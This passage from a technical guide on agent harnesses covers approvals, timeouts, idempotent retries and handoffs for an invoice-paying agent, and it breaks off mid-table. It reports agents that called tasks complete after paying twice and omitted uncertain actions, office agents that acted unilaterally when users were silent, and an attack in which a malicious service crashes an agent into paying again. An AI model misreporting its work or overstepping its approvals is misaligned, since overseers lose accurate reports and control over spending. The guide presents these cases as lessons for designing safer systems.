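A "yes" can reach the harness more than once. Holloran's examples are a double click, a retry after a timeout, and a crash after the action but before the software recorded it. Each approval should therefore cover a single payment and specify its payee, account, amount and invoice. The payment system should refuse any request that differs in any of these details, and any second request that uses the same approval.

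The payment system should record that the approval has been used, because it receives every request from every copy of the agent and can record the use in the same database operation that creates the payment. If only the harness keeps this record, restoring the harness from last night's backup makes the approval look unused again, and a second copy of the agent might not see the record at all.

A harness should accept an answer only if the request is still open. The Google tutorial's code doesn't check this. When a notice arrives that the employee has signed, the code sets the current step to "documents signed," whatever the step was before. If the signature service sent the notice again a week later, the record would return to that step and the agent could set up the employee's accounts a second time.

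When a company has its own approval system, LangChain suggests a stricter separation between the decision and the message that wakes the agent. The message only signals that someone has responded, so the agent looks up the decision in the approval system and pauses again if it is still pending. If the manager wants to pay $11,250 instead, that requires a new request with its own approval, because editing the old request would record a decision nobody made.

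Approvals also need to expire. A request can stay open until shortly before the invoice is due, but once the manager approves it, the agent should pay within minutes. Letting the approval expire after an hour leaves enough time for a restart. If it is still unused by then, something has gone wrong and the manager should look again.

The company should copy each approval into the task record, because the engine's own log may not last. AWS deletes the history of a finished execution after 14 days by default and after 90 days at most, but an auditor may ask about the payment a year later.

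### When nobody answers

Systems differ in how long they wait for an answer. LangGraph waits indefinitely. According to AWS's *CallbackOptions*, a request for an outside answer has no time limit unless the developer sets one. But AWS also limits the whole execution, to 24 hours by default and 366 days at most. With the default limit, the execution handling our invoice would have ended on Friday, and the manager's approval on Monday would have had nothing to resume.

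AWS's *Pause and resume* tells developers always to set a time limit on the wait, so the program can react when time runs out. Its example uses a 24-hour limit. If the developer leaves the limit on the whole execution at its default, that limit expires first because its clock started earlier, and the code for handling a missing answer never runs. The execution limit has to be longer than all the waits and the work after them.

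An agent with a time limit for getting an answer also needs a rule for what to do when the limit expires. Researchers at the University of Southern California faced this problem in 2000 with the Electric Elves, a system of office agents. Each of about ten users had an agent, named Friday, that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a presentation. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes what went wrong.

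The first version learned from its user's past choices when to ask and when to act. Once it had asked, it waited without limit. Colleagues gathered in the meeting room and sat there, because an agent was still waiting to hear whether its user would come. The researchers then added a rule that an agent would act on its own after five minutes without an answer, which caused different failures:

- One agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
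- Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation that Tambe did not want to give. It had generalized from a few examples, and acted when no answer came.
- A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

An agent also cancelled a meeting with Tambe's division director, but that was a bad generalization rather than a missing answer.

The time users took to answer helps explain why a fixed limit failed. On average, they took about five minutes at their desks, an hour on a handheld device, and two days when the question was whether to give a presentation. If answers arrive at random with those averages, as the researchers assumed, 63% of answers from a desk and 8% of those from a handheld arrive within five minutes. Answers about presentations almost never do, so the agent nearly always made those decisions alone.

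Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of who decides, for how long, and what happens next. They write *H* for asking the human, *A* for the agent acting, and *D* for postponing the deadline. The failed rule, *H*(5)*A*, was to ask, wait five minutes, and then act. An alternative is *HDHA*, in which the agent asks, postpones the meeting to gain time, asks again, and acts only if there is still no answer.

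Each strategy has an expected value. Let *P*(*t*) be the probability density of an answer at time *t*, *W*(*t*) the cost of having waited until then, and *S*(*T*) the chance that no answer has come by the deadline *T*. If the human's decision is worth *Q*ₕ and the agent's *Q*ₐ, then asking until *T* and acting afterward is worth

∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) [*Q*ₕ − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*) [*Q*ₐ − *W*(*T*)]

The agent should take the decision back when the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the benefit of the user's better judgment. If each hour of waiting does the same harm and the chance of an answer stays the same from hour to hour, the agent may never reach that point. Postponing helps most when the chance of an answer is moderate, because extra time makes little difference if the user is almost certain to answer soon or won't answer at all.

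When the researchers modelled a small meeting with the user at a desk, acting without asking scored 14.8, asking and then acting scored 41.9, and asking and waiting forever scored −277. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first was no better than acting without asking. Because the best strategy varied, the new version chose one based on the meeting and the user's location. It could postpone a meeting at most three times. Users could also set firm rules, such as never moving a meeting to lunchtime.

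The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months, and the new version did not repeat any of the serious mistakes. When it did make an error, it usually asked a few minutes too early. This was a before-and-after comparison within the team that built the system, with no control group. Some people also adapted to their agents by coming to meetings early, in case the agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a retrospective on what went wrong, lists privacy and office social norms among the project's lessons.

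The agents also ran auctions to choose presenters, in which costs and response times hardly varied. For these auctions, the researchers replaced their planning software with three lines of code for a fixed strategy, and the auctions closed at nearly the same times as before. Invoice approvals in a small accounts department are probably regular enough for a fixed rule too, provided that someone sets the deadlines to match how fast the managers actually answer.

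### A deadline and a default for the invoice

Suppose the $12,400 is due on Day 15. The harness can work backward from that date:

| When | What the harness does if it has no answer |
|---|---|
| Day 8, Monday, 2:00 p.m. | It reminds the finance manager |
| Day 9, Tuesday, 2:00 p.m. | It also asks the manager's deputy, who may approve this amount |
| Day 11, Thursday, 2:00 p.m. | It does not pay. It asks the supplier for another week and tells Marsh |

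The manager and the deputy should see the same request, so that the first answer closes it. Otherwise the deputy might approve a payment that the manager has just refused. The harness can also check the manager's calendar and, if the manager is on leave, send the request to the deputy on Day 4.

If the manager answers in time with probability 0.7, and the deputy answers 0.6 of the requests that the manager misses, the share that gets an answer is

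0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88

If the manager answers 70% of requests and the deputy answers 60% of the rest, 12% go unanswered, or six in a month with 50 requests. The deputy's rate has to be measured on requests the manager didn't answer. A deputy who normally answers most requests may answer far fewer in late December, when both are away. If the deputy's rate falls to 20%, the share of requests answered drops from 88% to 76%.

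For the remaining invoices, the company can pay late or pay without approval. Assume, as before, that 1% of payments are wrong, a reviewer notices 60% of those, and a review costs $15. Reviewing this invoice prevents $74.40 of losses on average, so holding it for a later review is cheaper if the late fee is below $74.40 − $15 = $59.40. The company should hold the invoice if the fee is a flat $40, but if the fee is 1.5%, or $186, paying without approval would cost less on average.

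Paying is still a poor default, because fraudsters would learn to send their invoices during the holidays. If 5% of the unanswered invoices were wrong, holding this one would be cheaper than paying it for any late fee up to $357. A wrong payment can also lose the whole $12,400, whereas the late fee has a known limit. And if silence counts as approval, the company's money can be spent without the manager's signature.

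Postponing is often better than either. Many suppliers will give a customer another week if asked by email, so this is the invoice agent's version of *D*. The agent should ask once for a long enough extension rather than repeatedly ask for short ones.

Some bills can't wait, such as the electricity bill when the supplier threatens to cut off the power. The manager can approve those in advance, for example by allowing a payment of up to $3,000 to one named account if nobody has answered by the day before the due date. This is an explicit approval with an amount, a payee and an end date, so the agent isn't treating silence as consent.

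### Testing the pause

A company should test these cases before the agent handles real money, with an imitation payment system and a clock that testers can move forward:

| Test | What should happen | A common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the server during the pause | The request stays open under the same ID, and the reminder goes out at its original time | The timer starts again from zero |
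| Approve the same request twice | One payment goes out, and the second click shows that the request is closed | Each click starts a run, and both runs pay |
| Approve after the deadline | Nothing goes out, and the manager learns that the request has expired | The answer vanishes, and the manager believes the company has paid |
| Never answer | The deputy, the supplier and Marsh each get a message on time, and nothing goes out | The invoice waits forever, or the whole execution ends before the deadline rule runs |
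| Change the supplier's account, then approve | The manager gets a new request | The money goes to the old account |

The restart test catches timers that exist only in the program's memory. AWS warns that an ordinary sleep command starts over on replay. A 24-hour reminder that relies on such a command would never go off on a server that restarts every night.

Saboo and Dong simulate a 48-hour laptop delivery delay by setting the stored step to the one just before the delivery, then checking that the agent continues correctly as if the 48 hours had passed. This takes seconds and tests the model's behavior well. But the process never stops, so the test can't show whether the storage, the timer and the wake-up message work. At least one test should stop the real process and start another.

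Once the agent is in use, counting requests at each step can reveal missing answers. AWS's *Observability best practices for Lambda durable functions* describes counting the card payments that start, the confirmations that arrive, the payments that pass a security check and the payments that finish. A drop between two counts shows where to look. For approvals, the harness can count requests sent, opened, answered and carried out. If managers open 49 of 50 requests but answer only 30, they are probably too busy or the requests are unclear. If they open only 20, the messages may be going to the wrong mailbox.

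## Retrying a failed step without doing it twice

On Monday at 11:31 a.m., a minute after the finance manager's approval, the harness sends the request to pay the supplier $12,400. The connection times out before a payment number comes back. Sending the request again is safe if the first one never arrived, but if it did, the supplier gets a second payment, for a total of $24,800.

An agent that never retried would avoid this risk, but it would rarely finish a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time. The chance that all of them succeed is

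0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Now let the harness retry each failed step once, and assume that the retry also succeeds 95% of the time, whatever went wrong before. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, and the chance that the whole task succeeds is

(1 − 0.05²)²⁰ ≈ 0.95

*Grounded Scaling* (2026) gives the general formula and warns that a fixed number of shared retries is less likely to be enough for a longer task. With two retries for the whole task, a 20-step task succeeds 91% of the time and a 40-step task only 65%. Sharing is still efficient, since a 20-step task with three shared retries succeeds 97% of the time, slightly more often than one with a single retry reserved for each step.

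### When failures are linked

These calculations assume that each retry succeeds or fails independently of earlier attempts, which is often untrue. If 1% of steps fail for a lasting reason, such as a closed bank account, retries can't raise the success rate of a 20-step task above 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) compares the formula for independent attempts with published results from coding agents. One agent solved 76.1% of its tasks at the first attempt. If its attempts were independent, it should have solved 98.6% within three, but it solved 81.2%. Yang argues that the failed attempt stays in the context window and misleads the next one. Some tasks are also too hard for the agent, and the two causes can't be separated using these figures. Two other agents started each attempt afresh and still fell far short. One should have solved 86.7% of its tasks within five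 attempts, but it solved 49.5%. Clearing the context before a retry may help, but it doesn't make the attempts independent.

### Matching the response to the failure

Agents often choose the wrong response to an error. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash, when it planned one step at a time, repeated an identical tool call in 30–45% of tasks on two benchmarks, often straight after that call had failed. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) found the opposite fault in smaller open models. When a temporary error made repeating the call the right response, five of the six models did so in at most 37% of cases.

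Telling an agent what went wrong helps much more than giving it extra attempts. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks where tools failed in ways the agents could recover from. On 200 of the tasks, the researchers gave agents that had failed either ten more rounds or a short description of the fault. The extra rounds raised success by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, depending on the model, and the description raised it by 25.5 to 35.5. A harness can often supply that description, because ordinary software can read an error code.

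For an unclear outcome, the harness needs an idempotency key, which is a label sent with a request so that the receiving system carries it out at most once. The responses for the invoice agent could look like this:

| What comes back | What it means | Response |
|---|---|---|
| "Too many requests" | The system refused the request for now | Wait, then send the same request |
| "The invoice number is missing" | The request contains a mistake | Correct it and send it again |
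| A timeout or a general server error | The payment may or may not have gone out | Look for the payment, or repeat the request with the same key |
| Confirmation of 18 payments from a batch of 30 | Part of the work took effect | Look up the other 12 before sending any of them again |
| A payment number for the wrong supplier | The action worked but was a mistake | Take a compensating action |
| "Account closed" or "permission denied" | The same request will keep failing | Stop and ask a person |

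The third row causes the most trouble because the message looks like a failure. *Advanced error handling*, from the payments company Stripe, tells developers to treat the result of a general server error (code 500) as unknown. It also warns them not to change a request and send it under a new key until they know the original failed and is no longer running.

Checking whether the first attempt worked is usually worth the delay. Suppose paying late costs the company $186, as in the earlier example, and it could not recover a duplicate payment of $12,400. Resending the request without a key then loses more on average than paying late if the chance that the first payment went through is above 186 / 12,400, or 1.5%. If the company expects to recover nine-tenths of the duplicate, the threshold rises to 15%.

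*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested software that checks whether a failed action took effect before retrying it. On a simulated invoice-recording task with frequent faults, an agent that retried blindly duplicated an action in 76% of runs. Adding the check and an idempotency key reduced that to 20%. The study used one small model and 25 runs per condition. On another task, an agent that checked and never retried did about as well as one that checked and retried, since each retry gives something another chance to go wrong.

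### Undoing a step

Some failures leave a task half done. Database designers long ago invented sagas to handle this. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga breaks a long transaction into small ones and gives each a compensating action that can undo its effects. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the steps that finished.

For an invoice agent, these actions vary in how much they can restore:

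| Step | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Record the invoice in the accounts | Reverse the entry | Both entries, in the history |
| Schedule a payment for 5 p.m. | Cancel it before 5 p.m. | Nothing, if the cancellation arrives in time |
| Send the payment | Ask the supplier to return the money | The whole loss, if the supplier refuses |
| Send the payment notice | Send a correction | A supplier who acted on the first notice |

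A compensating action can itself fail or time out. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also needs its own permission and may have to wait until the agent has undone later steps. If a refund request times out and the agent sends it again, the supplier might refund two payments, so refund requests need keys as well.

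Often the agent should retry the failed step and leave the completed ones alone. If the payment succeeds and the notice fails, it should retry the notice. Reversing a correct payment would cause a bigger problem than the missing email.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends sorting actions in advance by whether software can reverse them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorization for the last group. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. When a step can't be undone, *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that the system should give the user a decision instead of a rollback. For a payment to the wrong supplier, that means telling Marsh while the money may still be recoverable.

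### Limits on attempts, time and money

Retries can make an outage worse. If an overloaded service refuses most requests and programs try each one three times, its traffic can nearly triple. *Handling Overload*, another chapter of Google's reliability book, describes two limits Google sets. A program makes at most three attempts at a request, and retries must stay below 10% of all the requests it sends. The 10% limit generally keeps the increase in traffic to about a tenth.

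Google also allows retries only in the layer directly above the one that rejected the request. In an agent, several layers might retry independently. If the payment library, the harness and the model each make up to three attempts, one payment can produce 27 requests. Stripe's libraries can retry automatically, but the defaults vary by version, so developers have to check the settings in theirs. The harness is the best place to retry after temporary errors because it can repeat a request without another model call.

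For the payment, these limits would be reasonable:

- The harness makes three attempts, waiting one minute before the second and four minutes before the third. Longer waits give an overloaded system time to recover.
- It never sends a repeat after the key has expired.
- It counts an unconfirmed payment in full toward the weekly limit of $150,000. If the agent has paid $130,000 and has $15,000 unconfirmed, it has $5,000 left.

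When any of these limits stops the retries, the invoice needs a person.

### How often agents act twice

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents repeat an action that has already taken effect. Li, who works at Microsoft, built LIMBO, a test environment with six simulated services, including billing, email and ticketing. Agents carried out 12 kinds of office task, such as charging several customers for an invoice and then notifying finance. LIMBO could introduce any of 12 faults into a request. A hidden ledger recorded every action that took effect, so grading didn't depend on what the agents reported.

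The study covered 25,930 episodes and nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Several faults looked identical to the agent. After a timeout, for example, the service might never have carried out the request, might have carried it out but lost the reply, or might still carry it out 90 seconds later. The instructions required every action to happen exactly once.

This table shows the share of episodes with a duplicate. It leaves out GPT-4.1, which did not complete all its episodes:

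| What happened to the request | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, and only the acknowledgement went missing | 0.5% | 18% |
| It took effect, but the service returned a general server error | 8% | 47% |
| It was still in flight and took effect later | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models did well in the top row because they checked whether the action had already happened before repeating it. This check failed when the original request was still in flight, because they found nothing and sent the request again before the original took effect. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate of duplicates in these episodes, at 25%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest among the frontier models, at 72%. Recklessness alone doesn't explain the duplicates, since the agents finished the task 99% of the time and created duplicates in only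 0.6% of episodes when the service had never carried out the request.

When the network delivers a request twice, the agent sees no error to react to, so the only protection is to include an idempotency key with the first attempt.

Being able to check whether an action had taken effect sometimes led to more duplicates. In episodes where a faulty request had taken effect, frontier agents duplicated the action about 30% of the time when they could look it up. The rate was 13% when they couldn't, because they usually asked the simulated human operator instead. In one set of tests, GPT-6 Sol was told that the harness would check before any identical retry. It then asked the operator less often, and its duplicates from requests still in flight, which the harness's check couldn't detect either, rose from 50% to 71%.

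Changing the services had a much larger effect than changing the harness. At first only billing and one social media platform accepted idempotency keys. When Li made every action that needed a key accept one, the duplicate rate for four models fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached keys in 98% of episodes, without a harness forcing them to. Three commercial harnesses and a minimal one performed almost identically with the same models. A client that silently retried failed requests cut the share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%, because it repeated requests before the model saw the error.

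These percentages apply to requests that had already gone wrong. If an invoice agent makes 200 payments a month and one request in 1,000 times out while still in progress, a 56% duplicate rate means a little more than one double payment a year. The timeout rate is invented and could easily be too high or too low, and the services were simulated. Li added the tests with keys on every service after seeing the need for them, so they were not part of the registered plan. Duplicates became more common without the instruction to act exactly once, mostly among the weaker models, so a company should include that instruction.

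### Why checking is not enough

When a request times out at a service that accepts no idempotency keys, the request may have been lost, or the service may still carry it out later. Li proves that no agent, however capable, can tell which is true until the service carries out the request.

If a request is lost, an agent that always finishes the job must eventually send it again, say within time *T*. Now suppose the request is only delayed, by more than *T* plus the time the service's records take to update. Until it resends, the agent sees the same things as if the request were lost, so it resends in this case too. The original then takes effect, and the action happens twice. Checking alone therefore can't guarantee that the action happens exactly once.

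The proof does not apply in one case, when the service guarantees that a request takes effect within a known time or not at all. The agent can then wait that long, allow time for the records to update, and check whether the request took effect.

With a key, the agent doesn't need to know which case it is in. It repeats the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement. The service carries out each key's request at most once, and an acknowledgement means it has done so at least once, so the request runs exactly once. This assumes that the service eventually answers and keeps the key for as long as the agent retries.

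In the $12,400 example, the request went out at 11:31 a.m., and at 11:45 the payment system's records show no payment. The request may have been lost, or it may be stuck in a queue and take effect at 2:00 p.m. We also assume that the payment system drops any request it hasn't carried out within four hours, and that its records are at most 30 minutes behind.

| What the harness does | The original vanished | The original takes effect at 2:00 p.m. |
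|---|---|---|
| It has no key and sends the request again at 11:45 a.m. | Pays $12,400 | Pays $24,800 |
| It has no key, waits until 4:01 p.m. and looks again | Finds no payment and can safely send a new request | Finds the payment and stops |
| It sends the request again at 11:45 a.m. with the same key | Pays $12,400 | Pays $12,400 at 11:45, and the original does nothing at 2:00 |

Waiting also means that the agent needs a new approval if the original request was lost, because the manager's approval lasted only an hour. In the running example, the agent waited until Tuesday morning and found one payment. If it had found none, the 21-hour wait would have been long enough to rule out a late payment only if the payment system guaranteed that requests go through or fail in less time than that.

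Li also tested waiting. When every delayed request took effect after 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes and then checked got 99% of episodes exactly right. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour got 84% right, and the average episode took about 50 minutes. With keys on every service, agents got 92% right in under a minute. Waiting is a good choice when a service guarantees a short limit on delays, but few services publish one.

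### How idempotency keys work and when they expire

AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* explains why idempotency keys are useful. A program can easily ensure that an action happens at most once by sending one request, or at least once by repeating the request until it gets an answer. Ensuring that the action happens exactly once is harder and requires support from the receiving system.

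According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe stores the result of the first request it processes with each key and returns that result for every repeat. It returns an error if the repeat contains a different amount or account, so the harness has to store the exact request along with the key. Stripe stores failures too, so repeating a request that ended in a general server error returns the same error. The harness then has to check another way whether the payment went through.

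The stored result that a retry returns may also be out of date. If the manager has cancelled the payment since the first attempt, the result may still show success, so the agent should check the payment's current status before sending the supplier a notice.

Keys expire at very different times:

| Service | How long a key protects against duplicates |
|---|---|
| Chargebee's *Idempotent requests*, for billing | 30 minutes |
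| Stripe, main interface | At least 24 hours |
| Lead Bank's *Idempotent Requests* | 48 hours |
| Stripe, newer interface | 30 days |

An idempotency key's time limit starts when the receiving system first sees the key, so a pause for approval before the first attempt doesn't count towards it, but a wait afterwards does. If a payment times out at 4:00 p.m. on Friday and the agent resumes at 9:00 a.m. on Monday, 65 hours have passed, and at Lead Bank the key has expired. Retrying the request with that key could then pay the supplier again. Stripe tells developers to stop retrying after 24 hours, find out what happened, and contact Stripe support if they can't.

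Using one key for each approval avoids two errors, since each approval covers exactly one payment. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent, the action, its details and the time period. If a harness recomputed that key after a restart and a new time period had begun, the same payment would get a different key. A key based only on the invoice number would be the same for separate payments on that invoice. If the company pays $11,250 now and the disputed $1,150 next month, the payment system might refuse the second payment as a repeat of the first with a changed amount.

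The payment system should look up the key before it checks the approval. Otherwise, repeating a successful request would return "approval already used," and the agent might ask the manager for another approval.

### New wording after a restore

A key protects against duplicates only if the retry uses the same key. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent can fail to reuse it. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a random reference number, and the bank pays. A service that Bob controls then sends back a malformed reply that crashes the agent, and the software restores a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent now has no record of having paid, so it writes the request again with a new reference number. The bank treats this as a new payment and sends Bob another $500.

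The researchers tried this with a simulated bank that checked reference numbers for duplicates. All ten trials that restored the agent from a checkpoint produced a second payment, and none of the ten without a restore did. The test was small, with one coding agent running one open model and the checkpoint placed just before the payment. Still, the cause is general, because a model may write the same request differently the second time. Zheng and colleagues also found reports of repeated actions or related problems in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed.

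They propose that a separate model compare each new request with a log of past actions and decide whether it is a repeat. They haven't tested this, and the model could misjudge a request or be manipulated. For payments, the harness can avoid the need for this check by never asking the agent to write the request again.

Replay alone doesn't prevent a duplicate payment, because the program may crash after making the payment but before logging it. *Agent libOS* (2026) also concludes from earlier systems that a local log is not enough to prevent duplicate actions outside the program.

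### False reports of success

Agents rarely notice that they have acted twice. In the main part of Li's study, 1,279 episodes contained at least one duplicate, and the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them. In 80%, it also listed no actions with uncertain outcomes, although the report form asked for them. A person reading those reports would have had no reason to check further.

A receipt doesn't reveal a duplicate payment either. The second payment has a real payment number too, so the invoice's row looks correct with either number in it. To find duplicates, the company has to count payments. A nightly script can list the payments for each supplier and invoice, and alert the operator if there are more than the manager approved. It should include invoices the agent has already closed, because a delayed request may take effect after the agent has finished.

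Payment notices need less protection against duplicates than payments do. Many email systems don't accept idempotency keys, and their sent folders may lag, but a supplier is unlikely to mind getting the same notice twice, particularly if both show the same payment number. The agent can therefore resend a notice after a timeout and a quick check, though it would be careless to retry a payment this way.

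### Storing the key before the first attempt

The harness should create the key, because the model may omit or change it. In Li's tests with keys on every service, agents reused the original key in 432 retries of requests still in flight, and none produced a duplicate. Of 56 other retries where the first attempt had no key, 68% produced a duplicate. In two more, the agent made a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates.

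For the $12,400 payment, the harness would follow this order:

1. When the manager approves, it creates one key for that approval. It stores the key and the exact request in the invoice's row and changes the status to "payment unconfirmed."
2. It sends the stored request with the key. The model writes neither.
3. After a timeout, it sends the same stored request with the same key, up to the limit of three attempts.
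4. If it still has no answer, it stops sending and looks for the payment in the payment system's records.
5. If it finds the payment, it stores the payment number. If it can't tell what happened, it leaves the status unchanged and alerts the operator.
6. It creates a new key only after a new approval, and only once someone has established that the original request failed and can no longer take effect.

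If the server crashes after the harness stores the request and its key but before it sends the request, the record shows an attempt that never happened. The next run sends the stored request, and the supplier gets paid once. If the harness stored the key only after sending the request, a crash in between could lose the key, and a retry would need a new one.

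## Handing a task to a person and taking it back

Once the harness has used its three attempts without confirming whether the supplier has the money, the agent has nothing useful left to do, and someone has to call the bank. Depending on the bank's answer, that person may have to request a refund, send a new payment or calm an angry supplier. They therefore need the whole task, not just a yes-or-no question like the one the finance manager gets in an approval pause.

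### When the agent should give up a task

| Trigger | Example | Who gets the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Retries have run out | The agent has no payment number after three attempts, and the payment system's records are unclear | The operator |
| The decision is outside the agent's job | The supplier has merged with another company and wants the money in an account that isn't on the supplier list | Marsh |
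| The supplier asks for a person | An email says "please have someone call us" | The buyer |
| Instructions conflict | Two buyers share an order, and one accepts the goods while the other rejects them | Marsh |
| The agent has lost a system it needs | The delivery records have been unavailable for a day, and the invoice is due tomorrow | The buyer, who can phone the warehouse |

The harness can detect exhausted retries and a missing system from attempt counts and error codes. The other triggers depend on the model reading an email correctly, which it will sometimes fail to do. The phone number on the agent's payment notices should therefore also be on all its other emails, so a supplier can reach a person without going through the agent.

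During an outage, the agent should hand over only the invoices that are due before the system is likely to return.

### Offer and acceptance

In the example's task record, the buyer became the holder at 9:13 a.m. on Day 1, as soon as the agent had sent a message. If the buyer had been on vacation, the record would have named a holder who had never heard of the invoice. A safer transfer waits for the person to accept:

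1. The harness stops the agent from paying or writing to the supplier about this invoice.
2. It builds a handoff note from the task record and offers the invoice to one named person, with a time by which to answer.
3. Until that person accepts, the agent is still the holder. It may only send reminders and, if nobody answers, offer the invoice to the next person on a list.
4. When someone accepts, the harness changes the holder in the record.

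The list should end with Marsh, who can't decline because she answers for the agent's results. The task record also needs an "offered" status.

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) points out that the system must also handle actions already in progress during a takeover. It could abort them, finish the current step or roll back. If a payment request has already gone out, the handoff note should include its result, even if that is "unconfirmed."

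Software designers worked out most of the vocabulary for this long before language models. OASIS's *Web Services – Human Task* (2010), a specification known as WS-HumanTask, defines how programs give tasks to people. It distinguishes a task's potential owners, who may take it, from its actual owner, who has it. (This "actual owner" is the holder in the invoice record, not someone like Marsh who answers for an agent.)

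| Operation | What it does in WS-HumanTask | What the invoice also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A potential owner takes a waiting task and becomes its actual owner | Nothing, because claiming is accepting |
| Delegate | The task goes to another person, who becomes the actual owner immediately | The new person has to accept first |
| Release | The actual owner puts the task back for any potential owner to claim | Whoever releases it stays the holder until someone else accepts |
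| Escalate | When the task misses a deadline, the software notifies people or reassigns it | The old holder keeps it until the new one accepts |

People claim, delegate and release tasks, but the software escalates them automatically. In one of the specification's examples, nobody has started on an insurance claim after three days. The software reminds the potential owners if the claim is for less than 10,000 and reassigns the task to a named person if it is for more.

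The right-hand column is necessary because WS-HumanTask lets a task exist without an actual owner. A released or reassigned task has none until someone claims it. The software can also create a task when its search for suitable people finds nobody, and an administrator must then nominate someone. Having no owner may be acceptable for a task in a queue that a whole team watches, but an invoice with a due date needs a holder at all times.

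Two other rules in the specification are worth copying unchanged. The software must reject a claim on a task that someone already has, so if two buyers click "accept" at the same time, only one gets the invoice. The task's history stores the actual owner before and after every event, so you can count how often a task has changed owners.

### The handoff note

Suppose the freight dispute had gone differently. Nobody could find the colleague who had asked for express freight, so the finance manager approved only the $11,250 on the order, and the agent paid that on Day 9. On Day 10, a Wednesday, Norwell Components writes that it wants the other $1,150 and would like to talk to a person. The agent offers the invoice to the buyer, Ana Keller, with this note:

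| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| What the supplier asked | Norwell wants the unpaid $1,150.00 of its $12,400.00 invoice and has asked for a call. |
| What is settled | The goods arrived and match the order. The finance manager approved $11,250.00 and no freight. |
| What the agent has done | It paid $11,250.00 on Day 9, payment number 70318, and sent Norwell the payment notice. |
| What remains | Settle the $1,150.00, tell Norwell the result, and record a payment or a credit note. |
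| What is uncertain | Norwell says that someone here ordered express freight by phone. The agent has found no written request. |
| Deadline | Day 15, Monday, when the invoice is due |
| Decision needed | Does the company owe the freight charge? |

Keller's most expensive mistake would be to see an open invoice for $12,400 and pay it in full, so the entry on remaining work mentions only the $1,150. The harness should copy the amounts, dates and receipts from the task record. The model can write the entry on what is uncertain, labeled as the agent's own.

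Another option is to attach the full transcripts and let Keller find what she needs. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) compared the two approaches with coding agents. They interrupted an agent at 181 points in 75 programming tasks and had a second agent take over with one of four kinds of information: only the files, the files and a full log of what the first agent had done, a free-form summary, or a note with fixed headings.

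With one of the three successor models, Qwen, the results were:

| What the successor got | Tasks solved | Median number of actions and results in its log |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% | 99 |
| Files and full log | 52.5% | 41 |
| Files and summary | 51.4% | 53 |
| Files and structured note | 50.8% | 55 |

The information saved the successor a lot of rediscovery but had less effect on whether it solved the task. With two of the three models, neither kind of note produced a statistically significant improvement in tasks solved. Notes with fixed headings did no better than a free summary.

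The full log did best, but it would be too long for a person. It added about 80,000 characters to the successor's first prompt, which would take nearly an hour to read at ordinary speed. The structured note added about 2,800, which would take two minutes. Keller should get the note, with links to the transcripts in case she doubts something in it. KC and Budathoki likewise told successors to treat the notes as evidence and to check the files before relying on them.

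A company can test its handoff notes by giving the same half-finished invoice to several people. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) runs this kind of test with models. It gives every receiver the same history and handoff point, then scores whether the receiver recovers the relevant evidence and whether it meets the task's requirements.

### A contract fixed before the successor plans

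Even a receiver who has read a good note can forget part of the work. In *Do Not Restart*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in handoffs from a cheap model to a more capable one. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice and send the receipt. The first model has paid the invoice the user confirmed but has not sent the receipt. The second model must not pay again, switch to another invoice or report that everything is done.

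The method has three stages. Before the second model proposes anything, software writes a contract that lists the choices already settled, the effects already completed with their receipts, and the duties still open. Nobody can change the contract once it is written. The second model must then submit a plan for all the remaining work, using a copy of the systems to develop it if one is available. The software checks the whole plan against the contract before it allows any real change, and counts a duty as finished only when a real receipt arrives.

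The order matters because a reviewer can't tell from a plan alone what it leaves out. If the plan contains only "check the status and report success," each action is harmless and would pass a check. The reviewer can find the missing receipt only by comparing the plan with a list made independently of it.

Deng and colleagues tested the method on five sets of tool-use tasks. When GPT-5.4-mini started and GPT-5.5 took over, the average score was 70.8%, compared with 69.6% when GPT-5.5 did everything, at about 35% of the cost. With a newer OpenAI pair, GPT-5.6 Luna followed by GPT-5.6 Sol, the average was 70.8%, compared with 70.0% for Sol alone, at 22% of the cost. A capable second model didn't always make up for a poor start. When Claude Haiku 4.5 began the work and Sol finished it, the score was five points lower than Sol's alone.

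They also added the stages one at a time, with GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5:

| What governed the second model's work | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
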